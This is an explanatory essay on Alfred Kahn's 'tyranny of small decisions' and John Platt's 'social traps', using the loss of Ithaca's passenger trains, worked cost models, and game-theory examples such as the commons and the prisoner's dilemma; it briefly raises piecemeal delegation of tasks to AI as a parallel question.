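# The Tyranny of Small Decisions and Social Traps

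## Sensible choices with unwanted results: two ideas and their origins

The tyranny of small decisions and the social trap both describe how people who choose sensibly at every step can end up with a result they do not want. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn wrote about customers who decide on one trip or item at a time, and whose decisions can together settle a question they were never asked. In *Social Traps*, a 1972 address to American psychologists, John Platt wrote about rewards that arrive at once and losses that arrive later or fall on a whole group.

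Travellers in a small town are glad to have a train, but on most days the car or the bus suits them better, and they take the train only in bad weather. They buy too few tickets to cover the cost of the service, so the company closes the line, and they are dismayed to lose it.

A smoker enjoys each cigarette, and no single one does him any harm that he could notice. Some decades later he has lung cancer.

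In both cases somebody makes much the same small choice hundreds of times, with a real reason each time, and the damage comes from the whole series. Nobody chose the closure of the line or the smoker's disease. The smoker's own cigarettes were enough to cause the disease, though, and he could have avoided much of the risk by quitting early. A traveller who took the train every day would still have lost it, because one person's fares do not keep a line open. Even a traveller who knew the line would close had no reason, on any particular morning, to leave the car at home.

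Kahn was concerned with the size and time span of the choices that people get to make. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes passages from his essay in which customers' decisions range from a candy bar through a camping trip and a car to a house. Most of these decisions are smaller than those of the businesses that serve the customers, since a business has to estimate what many people will do over a long period and then commit itself. If a hundred consumers each pick the same option and the market responds to the total, Kahn wrote, it does not follow that they would have voted for the outcome if asked about it directly. He attributed the problem to "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers exercise their power to choose. The travellers could decide how to make each trip, but they had no say in whether the trains would keep running.

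Platt described two kinds of conflict. In the first, a person gains now but loses later, as in his example of the smoker. In the second, one person gains but the group loses. Kahn's travellers roughly fit the second kind, and this is where Platt's subject overlaps with Kahn's.

### From Kahn's essay to the study of social traps

Kahn taught economics at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and the closing of Ithaca's passenger railway set him thinking. His essay appeared in *Kyklos*, an international review of the social sciences, with a subtitle about market failures, imperfections and the limits of economics. Kahn did not oppose markets. Joskow and Noll, two economists who knew him, write in their memoir *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* that he thought all markets were imperfect but that policies meant to improve them often made things worse. He later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board,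 which then regulated American airlines, and used the post to press for deregulation.

Two years after Kahn's essay, Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*, about herders who ruin a pasture that they share. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published "The Ecology of Micromotives" in *The Public Interest*. Its 1974 reprint, *On the Ecology of Micromotives*, opens with the inventor of the traffic signal, who saw that self-discipline and good will would not keep a crossing orderly, because even courteous drivers lost time waiting for one another. By Platt's count, Schelling described several dozen situations in which people pursue modest private aims and produce a result that suits almost nobody. According to Planetizen, a website for city planners, his remedies were better communication, changed incentives and, where necessary, plain commands such as the red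 light.

Platt's group at Michigan had been studying how rewards shape behaviour and self-control. Its members were the economist John Cross, the game theorist Mel Guyer, the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton and Platt himself, who was interested in general systems theory. When they read Hardin and then Schelling, they saw that they could restate many of the examples in those articles in terms of reward and punishment. Platt presented the result to the American Psychological Association in Honolulu in September 1972, and *American Psychologist* published it in August 1973. His examples included Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods and an auction for a dollar bill.

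Platt also gave the example of a declining railway. As people switch to driving, he said, the service gets worse, so more people switch, until they sit in traffic jams wishing for the train. His references do not include Kahn. His version also adds a feedback that the simple story of the travellers lacks, because each departure makes the train less attractive to the remaining passengers.

Neither Kahn nor Platt blamed bad character. Platt said so explicitly, and contrasted his account with many others, including St Paul's on sin and the ethologists' on inherited aggression. He traced his central point to Alexander Hamilton, who had warned in the *Federalist Papers* that immediate personal advantage moves people more than the long-run public interest does. Platt thought that social traps included all the most intractable problems of cities and nations, and that studying them might become a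 discipline of its own. In 1972 he supported these claims with a classification of about 40 cases and subcases, but few measurements.

In 1980 Cross and Guyer published a book also titled *Social Traps*. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's phrase to the environment, using the piecemeal loss of coastal marshes as one example.

### Terms from economics

A *fixed cost* stays the same however much people use a thing, and a *marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit of use. Kahn (1979) used the telephone as an example in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*. The equipment in a subscriber's house costs a good deal to install, but the marginal cost of using it is then zero. The company has to recover the installation cost, and if it does so through the price of calls, it discourages calls that would have cost almost nothing. American regulators had loaded part of that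 cost onto long-distance calls between states. The Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, estimated that this had raised the price of those calls by 40 percent in 1974.

One more passenger in a half-empty carriage costs the railway almost nothing, but it has to pay for the crew, fuel and track whether the carriage is full or not. Which costs count as marginal depends on the size of the decision. A passenger deciding whether to travel on Tuesday affects hardly any of the railway's costs, while a company deciding whether to keep the line affects nearly all of them. Kahn's criticism of small decisions therefore had a basis in the ordinary accounting of railways and telephone companies.

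An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chooses. For example, a driver who joins a crowded road slows down everybody behind. Externalities can also be good. When a household gets a telephone, everyone who might want to call that household gains a little without paying for it. People used this argument to defend cheap telephone service, but Kahn accepted it only in part. He thought it justified a subsidy for being able to receive calls, and possibly for making a few, but gave very little support to unlimited free local calling. The smoker's cancer is not an externality, because it harms the person who chose to smoke.

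A *market failure* occurs when voluntary buying and selling leaves people worse off than another feasible arrangement would. Suppose ten households on a dark street would each pay 20 dollars for a lamp that costs 150 dollars. Together they value it at 200 dollars, but no household will buy it alone, so the street stays dark. Externalities are a common cause of market failures, since a seller who cannot charge for a benefit will supply too little of it.

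The word "feasible" matters in that definition because the lamp is a market failure only if the households, or a council on their behalf, can actually collect the money and put up the lamp for less than 200 dollars, including the trouble of organising it. Kahn insisted on this more as he gained experience. In 1979 he described his most energetic initiatives as chairman of New York's utility regulator as "little more than feeble efforts" to make up for the defects of regulated monopoly itself. Small decisions can therefore add up to a bad result even when nobody would have made the large decision well. Officials may also have to decide in small pieces. At the Civil Aeronautics Board, the law required Kahn to judge each airline's application to enter a route case by case. He at first favoured gradual deregulation, but came to want to go as far and as fast as the law allowed, because a half-finished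 transition produced distortions of its own.

### Terms from psychology and game theory

*Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to be repeated, even if the consequence looks unpleasant. Scolding a child for misbehaving, for example, may lead to more misbehaviour, because a scolding is a form of attention. Platt took the idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who analysed behaviour as a sequence of situation, act and result. Skinner stressed that results within a second or a few seconds shape behaviour far more than results that come an hour later or, like grades, at the end of term. Platt argued that a learner can link a quick result to the act that produced it, whereas a late one could belong to any of thousands of earlier acts. A smoker gets a reward from each puff at once, but cannot trace a later illness to any particular cigarette.

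Critics often objected that the definition of reinforcement is circular, since a consequence counts as reinforcing if the behaviour increases, and the behaviour supposedly increases because the consequence is reinforcing. Platt replied that "the survival of the fittest" is also circular but still useful, and that food, water, praise and random jackpots work predictably across many species. His answer is fair when an observer can name the reward before watching the behaviour, as with nicotine. It is weaker for arms races, another of Platt's cases, because the main evidence that governments are being rewarded for building arms is that they keep building them.

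The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed. In Platt's telling, the police hold two suspects apart and invite each of them to talk. If both stay silent, they get off lightly. If both talk, they get the standard sentence, and if only one talks, he goes free with a reward while the other serves double. With invented numbers, and leaving out the reward, the sentences look like this:

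| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 1 year, B 1 year | A 10 years, B free |
| **A talks** | A free, B 10 years | A 5 years, B 5 years |

If B stays silent, A goes free by talking and serves one year by staying silent. If B talks, A serves five years by talking and ten by staying silent. Talking is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so if both reason carefully, they serve five years each when they could have served one each by both staying silent.

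People who play the game repeatedly do not always end up in that corner of the table. Platt's institute had student volunteers play thousands of such games for real money. Some pairs played hundreds of rounds, and some players unknowingly faced a computer or a confederate who followed a set pattern. Players tended to settle into steady cooperation or steady conflict, seemingly depending on the first few rounds. Platt gave no figures for how often each happened, so this is a summary of his colleagues' experience and of limited use as a measurement. It does suggest that early moves can determine which later moves are profitable, which the table does not show.

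The *tragedy of the commons* is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more. Suppose ten owners graze cattle on one pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars, but the grass it eats costs the group 150 dollars, or 15 dollars each. Adding a cow therefore leaves its owner 85 dollars better off and the group 50 dollars worse off. If all ten add one, each gains 100 dollars and loses 150, ending up 50 dollars worse off. The payoffs have the same structure as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players.

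Platt drew two conclusions from the commons that also apply to the train. One or two people voluntarily keeping their cows at home will not save the grass, and adding a cow is not wrong in itself, since the pasture could feed a small enough herd. He also thought Hardin had portrayed his herders as much more stupid than real ones, because communities have long shared scarce things by licence, lottery, ticket or custom. This objection limits Hardin's story to pastures without such rules, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

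A person or firm can hand work to AI systems one task at a time without ever deciding on the total, a practice called *piecemeal delegation* here. The question is whether this follows the pattern Kahn and Platt described, where each handover makes sense but the same people would have refused the total, because it harms them later or harms others.

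## Kahn's argument: the railway at Ithaca

### How Ithaca lost its trains

By the 1950s only the Lehigh Valley Railroad still carried passengers to and from Ithaca. A rival, the Lackawanna, had ended its passenger service there long before it left town in December 1956. Clarey (1956), in *Seven-Car Train Pulls DL&W Out of Ithaca*, described the Lackawanna's last train, a short freight carrying scrap and the fittings of the freight office, and mentioned the disused passenger station.

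The Lehigh Valley had laid its tracks to carry coal. Simon (2017), in *Passenger Trains of the Lehigh Valley Railroad*, points out that they missed many of the larger cities, and that competitors ran faster and more comfortable trains to nearly all the big cities the company served. Some of the coaches it had ordered in 1911, with seats that did not recline, were still running when the service ended fifty years later. Travellers who took the car, the bus or the plane in good weather were choosing something better, which is consistent with Kahn's argument.

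The best-known train through Ithaca was the Black Diamond, which had run between the New York area and Buffalo since 1896. According to *Lehigh Valley Railroad Passenger Service Discontinuances*, a list of dates compiled by a railway enthusiast, it lost its dining car in stages during 1955 and 1956 and its parlour car in its final months. By the end it had one coach and a café car, besides the baggage and mail cars. *The Lehigh* (2017), a local history from nearby Interlaken, quotes a newspaper report that the railway carried only 1,700 passengers in the first 17 days of 1959, even counting commuters from New Jersey. The last westbound run had few passengers, which the conductor called about normal for any day in a newspaper story reprinted in *Black Diamond, Trumansburg, NY in 1959* (2011).

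The company could not simply stop its passenger trains. State commissions had decided such matters until 1958, when the federal Transportation Act let a railway drop an interstate train by posting a notice in advance. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, could still investigate. As *Administrative Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains, it could order the train to continue if it found that public convenience and necessity required it and that the burden on commerce was not undue. The Lehigh Valley proposed to end its passenger service on 12 January 1959. According to Time's *Red-Ink Express*, the Commission made it continue for up to four months while it investigated. The Black Diamond ran for the last time on 11 May, as the four months ran out.

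Futility Closet treats that as the end of the service, but the enthusiast's list shows another train, the Maple Leaf, moving onto the Ithaca route two weeks later and running until February 1961. So the town kept a train for almost two more years, though at bad hours. The Geneva Times' *Last of the Railroad* (1961) reports that the last trains stopped at Geneva, the next junction towards Buffalo, at 12:45 and 4:03 in the morning, so they must have reached Ithaca in the middle of the night as well.

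A Canadian newspaper reported that week that about 700 passengers a day had used the railway's four remaining trains and that the Commission had found the loads inadequate. That is seven times the daily count for January 1959, when the company was running more trains, so one of the two counts is probably wrong or covers only part of the traffic. The newspaper also reported that the company lost $3,570,933 on passengers in 1958 and $1,583,999 in 1959. At 700 passengers a day, the 1959 loss was about $6 per passenger, but this is a rough estimate because the company dropped several trains partway through that year.

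A vice-president of the railway blamed cars, aeroplanes and two competing railways, whose shorter routes between New York and Buffalo saved an hour and a half to two hours. Through passengers could switch to those railways, but Ithaca's residents had fewer alternatives, since one of the two was the successor to the Lackawanna, which had already stopped serving Ithaca.

Passenger service was declining across the country too. A railway executive quoted in American Heritage estimated that the number of intercity passenger trains fell from 11,000 in 1946 to 1,300 in 1964. Kahn saw the decline in Ithaca himself. He had joined Cornell in 1947, according to Joskow and Noll, and had taught there for about twelve years when the Black Diamond stopped running.

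### Many choices about trips, one choice about the train

Kahn made this argument in his 1966 essay and again in his textbook *The Economics of Regulation*. He first distinguished the *small decisions* that travellers made, one trip at a time, from the *large decision* that the railway based on them, about whether to run any passenger service at all. He called the large decision "virtually all-or-nothing and once-and-for-all".

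The railway cut its service more gradually than Kahn's phrase suggests. The Lehigh Valley took off a dining car, then a parlour car, then the Black Diamond, and ran the Maple Leaf for another twenty months. After each cut, travellers were comparing driving with a worse train service, which is the feedback that Platt described. Kahn's phrase fits the last train much better, because the railway could not usefully run half a train, and a company that has dismissed its crews and sold its coaches will not bring them back for one snowy week.

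No single trip made a noticeable difference to any of this. Kahn thought a traveller had no rational basis for believing that one drive to New York endangered the railway, although not everyone agrees that people may ignore effects because they are tiny. The traveller also reasonably assumed that the train would be there next time. But every trip by car took a fare away from the railway. Kahn generalised this to any two options x and y, writing that choosing x "constitutes also a vote for eliminating the possibility thereafter of choosing y".

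Unlike voters, who at least know what they are deciding, the hundred consumers in Kahn's essay were never asked about the combined result of their purchases, which they might have voted against. An example with invented numbers shows how people's purchases can lead to a result they would have rejected.

Suppose that a hundred travellers each make 55 journeys a year. On 50 of them the weather is fine, and driving is worth $3 more to each traveller than taking the train. On the other five it snows, and having no train would cost each traveller $40. Everyone would like to drive in fine weather and take the train in snow, but if they all do, the railway sells 500 tickets a year instead of 5,500, and it closes. Each traveller then loses 5 × $40 = $200 a year. If they had all taken the train every time, each would have given up 50 × $3 = $150.

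Given a choice between those two outcomes, all hundred would have voted to ride the train all year, because each would have been $50 better off. But nobody offered them that choice, so they decided how to travel one fine morning at a time, and each time driving was worth $3 more.

Kahn concluded that ticket sales understated what the service was worth to its passengers. To measure the gap, he proposed a thought experiment, the *pledge test*. Each person in the towns along the line asks himself how much he would promise to pay regularly, say every year, to keep the trains available. Kahn imagined him paying by buying tickets in advance. If that sum exceeds the fares he actually paid, the loss of the service was to that extent a market failure. Kahn found that his own pledge would have exceeded his fares.

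The Interstate Commerce Commission had to consider the service as a whole. It could keep the trains running if the public needed them, and it investigated before it let them stop. But according to newspaper reports of its decision, it judged the need by the number of passengers. If Kahn was right, that was the wrong evidence, because passenger numbers are only the sum of the small decisions, and officials who rely on them can repeat the error even when they are making the large decision.

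### A line that loses money and is worth keeping

A simple model shows how a railway could fail to cover its costs although its passengers would gladly have covered them.

Suppose a line serves 1,000 residents who are all alike. At a fare of *p* dollars, each of them takes 0.2 × (37 − *p*) trips a year. Nobody travels at $37, and every $5 off the fare adds one trip per resident. A resident's first trip of the year is therefore worth $34.50 to him, his second $29.50, and so on down in steps of $5 to the seventh, which is worth $4.50. Each trip costs the railway $2. Keeping the line open costs $100,000 a year, however many people ride.

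The railway earns *p* − 2 dollars on every trip, so what it has left each year after paying for the trips themselves is

1,000 × 0.2 × (37 − *p*) × (*p* − 2).

The railway's total earnings toward the cost of the line are zero when the fare is $2 and again when it is $37, and they are largest halfway between, at $19.50. At that fare each resident takes 3.5 trips, and the railway earns $17.50 on each of 3,500 trips. The total of $61,250 is $38,750 short of the cost of the line. Any other single fare would leave a larger shortfall, so the railway closes the line.

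Now suppose the fare is only $2. Each resident takes seven trips, which are worth $136.50 to him in total and cost him $14, so access to the line at that fare is worth $122.50 a year to him. If the railway charges $100 for an annual pass and $2 for each trip, 1,000 passes pay for the line, the fares pay for the trips, and each resident is $22.50 better off than with no railway.

The same thing can happen without a fare cut, in a way closer to Kahn's prepaid tickets. Suppose the railway keeps its fare of $19.50 but sells tickets only in books of six, for $117. Six trips are worth $132 to a resident, so if he has to choose between the book and no train, he buys the book and gains $15. The railway earns $17.50 on each of 6,000 trips, or $105,000, and stays open.

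When he can buy tickets one at a time, the same resident stops after the third or fourth. A fifth trip would cost $19.50 and be worth $14.50 to him. If he took it out of loyalty to the line, he would lose $5 and close very little of a $38,750 gap. All 1,000 residents think the same way, so they lose a train that each would have paid $117 a year to keep.

### Option demand

Kahn's travellers bought some tickets, but people who never take a train may also value it because they might need it one day. *Option demand* is the willingness to pay to keep available something that one may rarely or never use. The economist Weisbrod (1964) introduced the idea in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, two years before Kahn's essay.

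Only one patient can use a hospital bed at a time, so in that respect a hospital sells an ordinary service. But everyone in the district benefits from knowing that the hospital is there, and one person's reassurance takes nothing away from anyone else's. Weisbrod saw that this matters most when people buy a service rarely and cannot predict when they will want it, and when restarting it after it has stopped would be expensive or impossible. His examples also included national parks and urban transit. In such cases user fees can fall short of the service's value to everyone, and he argued that it may then be right to subsidise it or run it publicly.

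A railway that people rely on in snowstorms meets both conditions. Kahn's test can also include option demand, since he imagined everyone in the towns along the line making a pledge, whether or not they rode the trains.

Option demand can change whether a line is worth keeping. Suppose the line in the model cost $150,000 a year to keep open. The residents value access at $122,500 in total, so they would do better to let it close. But suppose 2,000 people in the surrounding countryside never ride, and would each pay $15 a year for the option. That adds $30,000 and brings the total to $152,500, so the line is worth keeping.

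It is easy to count the same benefit twice in sums like this one. A resident who expects to take two trips in the snow has already included them in his seven, so only what he would pay on top of that, in case he needs more, counts as option demand. Part of what looks like option demand may also come from fares that are too rigid. Each of the hundred travellers in the earlier example would pay up to $40 extra for a train in the snow. If the railway could charge that much on snowy days, it would collect up to $20,000 from them, but still nothing from people who ended up not having to travel in the snow.

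### Testing the pledge test

Kahn's comparison of pledges with fares leaves out the cost of running the trains. Nearly everyone who buys something would have paid a little more for it if necessary. A café's regular customers value their coffee at more than they pay for it, so they would have pledged something to keep the café open. If that were enough to show a market failure, the closing of almost any shop would count as one. Closing a line makes people worse off only if their pledges also exceed the cost of running it.

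In the model, the second column shows what the railway has left at its best single fare after paying for the line, and the third shows what residents would gain from $2 trips after paying for it.

| Yearly cost of the line | Railway's profit or loss at $19.50 | Residents' gain or loss with $2 trips |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $11,250 profit | $72,500 gain |
| $100,000 | $38,750 loss | $22,500 gain |
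| $150,000 | $88,750 loss | $27,500 loss |

In the first row the line stays open without any help. In the second it closes, and the residents lose something they would have paid for. In the third it also closes, but they are better off without it, if option demand is left aside. In all three rows, a resident spends $68.25 a year on fares at $19.50 a trip and would pledge up to $136.50 for the seven trips he would take at $2. Since his pledge always exceeds his fares, comparing the two does not distinguish the second case from the third.

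Where he states the test, Kahn does not compare the pledges with the cost of the service. He may have taken that comparison for granted. His phrase "to that extent" can be read to mean only that the difference between pledges and fares measures a value that the railway's revenue missed, which is correct. The comparison with cost also fits the rest of his work. Joskow and Noll trace his interest in the best that can be done in an imperfect world to 1966, and an arrangement that costs more than it is worth does not meet that standard.

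It is unclear whether people along the real railway would have pledged enough to cover its loss. At a loss of roughly $6 a passenger, someone who rode ten times a year would have had to pledge about $60 a year on top of his fares, unless people who did not ride contributed too. The $6 figure may be too high, because it depends on how the company divided the cost of shared track and staff between passengers and freight. Freight trains kept running, so some of those costs remained after the passenger service ended. Kahn gave no estimate of what other people would have paid, and his own pledge does not show whether the total would have covered the loss.

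Honest pledges are also hard to get. If pledges aren't binding, residents who like trains have a reason to name large sums, since doing so costs them nothing. If pledges are binding, residents may name small sums and hope that their neighbours will pay for a line they can then use. An annual pass deals with the second problem for riders, since nobody can travel at $2 without one. It works less well for people in the countryside. A railway could refuse to sell them tickets in a blizzard unless they had paid for the year, but it would lose fares and turn away stranded people.

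Kahn asked each person to declare the sum only to himself. This removes the reason to mislead others, but people can still easily overstate a sum they will never have to hand over. Kahn reported only his own answer, and an economics professor who regretted losing the train was probably not typical of people in the towns along the line, some of which had a choice of railways.

A pledge may also be too small because people can only promise money that they have. According to Resources' *The Sale of Solitude*, someone with a bare subsistence income who spends much of the year in a wilderness area could pay very little to use it, but if he lost it, the sum needed to make him feel as well off as before might exceed his whole income. An elderly resident of Ithaca without a car could have been in the same position. Kahn's test measures what she could pay to keep the train, which is the relevant sum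 if the town had no claim to it. If the town did have a claim, the relevant sum is what she would accept to give the train up. The 1958 law fell between these two cases, since it let the railway give notice but also let the Commission overrule it.

### Whether fixed costs explain the whole case

The problem in the model comes from the $100,000 fixed cost. If the railway's only cost were $2 a trip, it could keep serving anyone willing to pay $2, and a fall in traffic would shrink the service but not end it. Real railways have heavy fixed costs, as Regulation's *Using Competition as a Guide* (1987) notes. This raises the question of whether Kahn merely gave a new name to a familiar problem with fixed costs.

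To test whether small decisions are to blame, suppose each of the 1,000 residents decides once whether to buy a pass for the whole year. Half value access to the line at $180 a year and half at $65, so together they still value it at $122,500. If the railway charges $180 for the pass, it sells 500 and takes in $90,000. If it charges $65, it sells 1,000 and takes in $65,000. No single price brings in $100,000, so the line closes even though every resident has made the large decision. In this case it closes because its cost is fixed and the railway cannot charge each person what access is worth to him.

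The economist Joel Waldfogel describes a related problem in work that Knowledge at Wharton summarises. He argues that high fixed costs limit how many products a market can profitably offer, so people whose tastes differ from those of larger groups, whom he calls preference minorities, may find nothing made for them. Ithaca's rail travellers were in a similar position. The company was selling a route from New York to Buffalo, and most people making that trip had a faster way to travel.

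But small decisions can also cause harm themselves, as the book of six tickets shows. Selling books instead of single tickets changes only the size of the purchase, not the cost of the line, the fare, the residents or their liking for trains, yet it raises the railway's surplus over trip costs from $61,250 to $105,000. Fixed costs explain why the town loses the whole service and not just part of it. Ticket sales fall short of what the service is worth partly because each purchase is small, but also because prices are uniform and some people value the line without riding it.

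If books of tickets or annual passes would have covered the cost, the railway had a strong reason to sell them, because it was losing more than a million dollars a year. Perhaps travellers differed too much for any one pass to work, or perhaps they did not value the train as highly as Kahn did. His argument shows how a company acting sensibly could close a line that its passengers would have paid to keep, but not that this happened with the Lehigh Valley.

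### Air travellers and the price of comfort

Kahn did not think small purchases always lead to results that buyers don't want. Under federal regulation, American airlines could not compete by cutting fares, so they competed with frequent flights, bigger planes, designer uniforms and piano bars. After deregulation, fares fell, planes filled up, and many of the extras began to disappear. Passengers complained, business travellers most of all. Rose (2012), in *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn*, quotes Kahn's 2004 conclusion that competition had convinced the airlines that "most travelers are willing to sacrifice comfort for lower fares".

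Kahn could consistently accept for air travel the kind of evidence he had rejected for the railway, because an air passenger gets his legroom on the same flight that he pays for. In both cases people bought the cheaper or handier thing one trip at a time and then regretted what had gone. But if a passenger would give $40 for more room, an airline can charge him $40, and the sale pays for the room. The railway provided the assurance of a train if the roads were bad, even on days when nobody bought a ticket, and a ticket for a particular trip could not pay for that assurance.

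Both cases involve fixed costs, so the difference lies mainly in when the benefit arrives and whether the seller can charge for it then.

The airline evidence has limits too, because once most carriers have fitted more seats into their planes, a passenger who would pay a little extra for a little more room may not find it on sale. His choice of the cheap seat is then weak evidence of what he wanted. Kahn (2008), in *A Grateful Response and Supplement*, put the rise in the share of seats filled at 25 to 30 percentage points and acknowledged that the crowding was often severe and sometimes intolerable. He defended the change by arguing that regulation had never let people of modest means choose economy over comfort. In 1978 he had said that the efficient way to decide how much costlier service to provide was to let customers choose between it and cheaper combinations of price and quality.

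That approach works for things customers can compare when they buy a ticket. Kahn was less certain about services people value because they are available at all hours. In the same 2008 address, he admitted he was still ambivalent about rules that require city buses, cable television and telephone companies to serve everyone around the clock.

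## What makes a situation a social trap

Platt used the term "social trap" for cases where people, organisations or societies start in some direction, later find it unpleasant or lethal, and see no easy way back. They are like a fish that swims easily into a trap and cannot get out. Many misfortunes fit that description, so his group also wrote a narrower definition based on reward and punishment.

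### The trap and the fence

A *situation*, S, is whatever faces a person at the moment of acting, such as a packet of cigarettes on the table after dinner. A *behaviour*, B, is what he then does, and a *result*, R, is what follows. A plus sign marks a result that makes the behaviour more likely the next time the situation comes up, and a minus sign marks one that makes it less likely. Platt wrote the person's actions on an upper line and the contributions of the surroundings on a lower one:

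```
Trap:        B
         S       R_S+  . . .  R_L−

Fence:       B
         S       R_S−  . . .  R_L+
```

The subscript S in R_S stands for "short-run", not "situation". The subscript L stands for "long-run", and the dots stand for the time in between. In a trap, an early reward leads people to do something that harms them later. In a *social fence*, which Platt also called a countertrap, an early cost stops people from doing something that would help them later. For example, people may not save for old age because they would have to give up pleasures now and would get the money back with interest only after many years.

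The same notation works for conflicts between one person and a group, with R_P for the personal result and R_G for the group's. A trap combines R_P+ with R_G−, and a fence combines R_P− with R_G+. The harm to the group need not be delayed, since a driver who joins a crowded road slows the cars behind him at once.

Platt defines a minus as marking a result that makes the behaviour less likely next time, but this definition does not fit R_L. Lung cancer at sixty does not discourage a man from smoking at twenty, and if it did, he would not be in a trap. So the minus on R_L can only mean that the result is bad for him. An observer can check R_S+ by watching whether the man lights another cigarette, but someone has to judge whether R_L is bad. That judgement is easy for cancer and much harder for some of Platt's other examples.

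### The circle in the definition of reward

Labeling short-run results as positive or negative is difficult because the definition of reinforcement is circular. A reinforcer is identified by its effect on the behavior it is meant to explain. Platt thought that psychologists still define reinforcers much better than biologists define fitness, because the same rewards work on many species.

The argument was already decades old. *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) quotes a text that admitted the circle but found a "partial escape" from it. A stimulus such as food, which works as a reward in one situation, also works in other situations and with other animals, so an experimenter can identify it as a reward in one setting and use that to predict behaviour in another. The paper also quotes Ernest Hilgard, who in 1948 denied that there was any circle in the version by Edward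 Thorndike, an earlier student of animal learning, on the grounds that Thorndike had specified, independently of their effect on learning, which states of affairs were satisfying or annoying.

A practical check on any supposed trap is to name the reward and see whether it also influences people in other situations. The time saved by driving passes, since travellers between New York and Buffalo also paid for faster trains and for planes. Fear of reprisals, which Platt used to explain why witnesses stay silent, passes too, since he pointed out that people in both Sicily and America are reluctant to testify against the Mafia. But he also said that chains of reinforcement keep federal bureaus going, and he named no particular reward, so that claim can't be checked this way.

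### One person alone

Platt divided his cases into three classes, each of which can include both traps and fences. In a one-person trap, the same person gets the reward and suffers the bad consequences.

The simplest cause of a social trap is a delay between a behavior's rewards and its harm, as with smoking. Overeating also brings the pleasure of the food, and perhaps a mother's approval, long before any heart attack.

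Ignorance can also create a trap. Platt remarked that in the long run "ignorance is as lethal as evil". A fish swims into a trap without knowing that it cannot get out, and a man who shoots a friend with a gun "didn't know it was loaded".

The third way is through a *sliding reinforcer*, a reward that shrinks and turns into a punishment as the behaviour is repeated. A drug user enjoys his first doses among friends, but later he needs the drug and regrets it for most of his waking hours. Unlike a smoker, who may enjoy his last cigarette as much as his first, he can tell that something is wrong because each dose is worse than the ones he remembers. He carries on from habit, or in the hope that the next dose will be as good as the early ones.

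Platt thought whole societies had the same problem. Large families, he said, had once been a delight and helped people survive, but had become expensive and crowded everyone. Electric power had brought comfort and was now bringing pollution. These examples show how easily one behaviour can fall into several classes. In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of research on cooperation, the psychologist Dawes (1980) also discussed large families, using the example of Indian women who could expect to outlive their husbands and had only their sons to support them in old age. For such a woman, children were a burden at first and a benefit later, the reverse of a one-person trap. Dawes thought the harm came from the combined effect of many large families, because a growing population made a public pension impossible. To classify a case, one therefore has to say who bears each result and when.

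### The missing hero

Some group problems would disappear if one person acted, but nobody does. Platt's main example is a scene that Schelling imagined. On a summer Sunday evening, thousands of cars are returning from Cape Cod on a two-lane road when a mattress falls off a station wagon into the northbound lane. Each driver waits for a gap in the southbound traffic and steers round the mattress, and a jam builds up for miles. Drivers far back do not know what is wrong. Those who reach the mattress have waited so long that they only want to get past, and those who have passed it have no reason to go back.

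Suppose that moving the mattress takes three minutes, steering around it takes half a minute, and 600 cars are still behind. A driver who stops loses two and a half minutes and takes some risk by walking onto the road, but he saves the drivers behind him five hours in total. In Platt's terms this is a fence, because the driver's personal loss (R_P−) blocks the group's gain (R_G+). Unlike the overgrazed pasture, this problem needs only one volunteer.

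The best-known case in this class is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to Platt, more than 30 neighbours watched from their windows and none called the police, each perhaps hoping that someone else would. Later investigation showed that the newspaper story behind this account greatly exaggerated how many people saw the attack, so the case is poor evidence for his explanation.

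Platt also described a winter drive in Utah in a caravan of 14 cars with a group of mostly Mormon students. They kept checking that nobody had dropped out, and stopped several times so that the men could push a car that was sliding off the road. Platt took this to show the effect of moral training, but it might equally show the effect of acquaintance. The students were going to the same party and each might need a push himself, whereas the drivers from Cape Cod were strangers who would never meet again.

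### Individual goods and a collective bad

In Platt's remaining class of traps, pursuing a personal gain is harmless when few people do it but causes damage when many do. He included Hardin's pasture, the prisoner's dilemma, and an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders must both pay.

In Dawes's figures for the pasture, ten bulls grow to 1,000 pounds each, or 10,000 pounds in all, but eleven reach only 900 pounds each, or 9,900 pounds in all. If each of ten herdsmen starts with one bull, the man who adds the eleventh goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800, a gain of 800. His nine neighbours lose 100 pounds each, so the group as a whole loses 100.

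Situations like this are often *social dilemmas*, as Dawes defined them. In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. This definition compares each person's payoff only with what the same person would get otherwise. Dawes preferred this because it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience against the discomfort of a cyclist breathing his exhaust. Platt's R_G seems to require such comparisons between people whenever some members of the group gain while others lose.

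According to Dawes, most but not all social dilemmas are also social traps. Some involve no delay. In others, so many people choose selfishly that even the selfish choice is punished, but cooperating would be worse. A country in an arms race may be in that position if arming is ruinous and disarming alone is more dangerous still. The formula for a trap includes a reward, whereas this country gets only a lesser punishment. A reinforcement theorist could count escape from something worse as a reward, and Platt needs that reading to keep the arms race and the later bids in the dollar auction on his list of traps.

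### Patterns that keep themselves going

Many traps persist because each person's response keeps bringing about the next person's. Platt called such behaviour "locked-in" and distinguished three patterns.

The *invisible hand* is Adam Smith's phrase for the way competition draws prices and wages towards a middle value without anyone arranging it. Platt thought majority voting pulled political parties towards the centre in a similar way.

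With the *invisible fist*, competition drives things away from the middle, and past some point they cannot return. Platt's example from economics is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one, until only poor coins circulate. Platt also included arms races, pollution, the loss of good railway service, and the decline of American cities, where slum clearance moved poor people into other districts and richer residents left for the suburbs to escape taxes.

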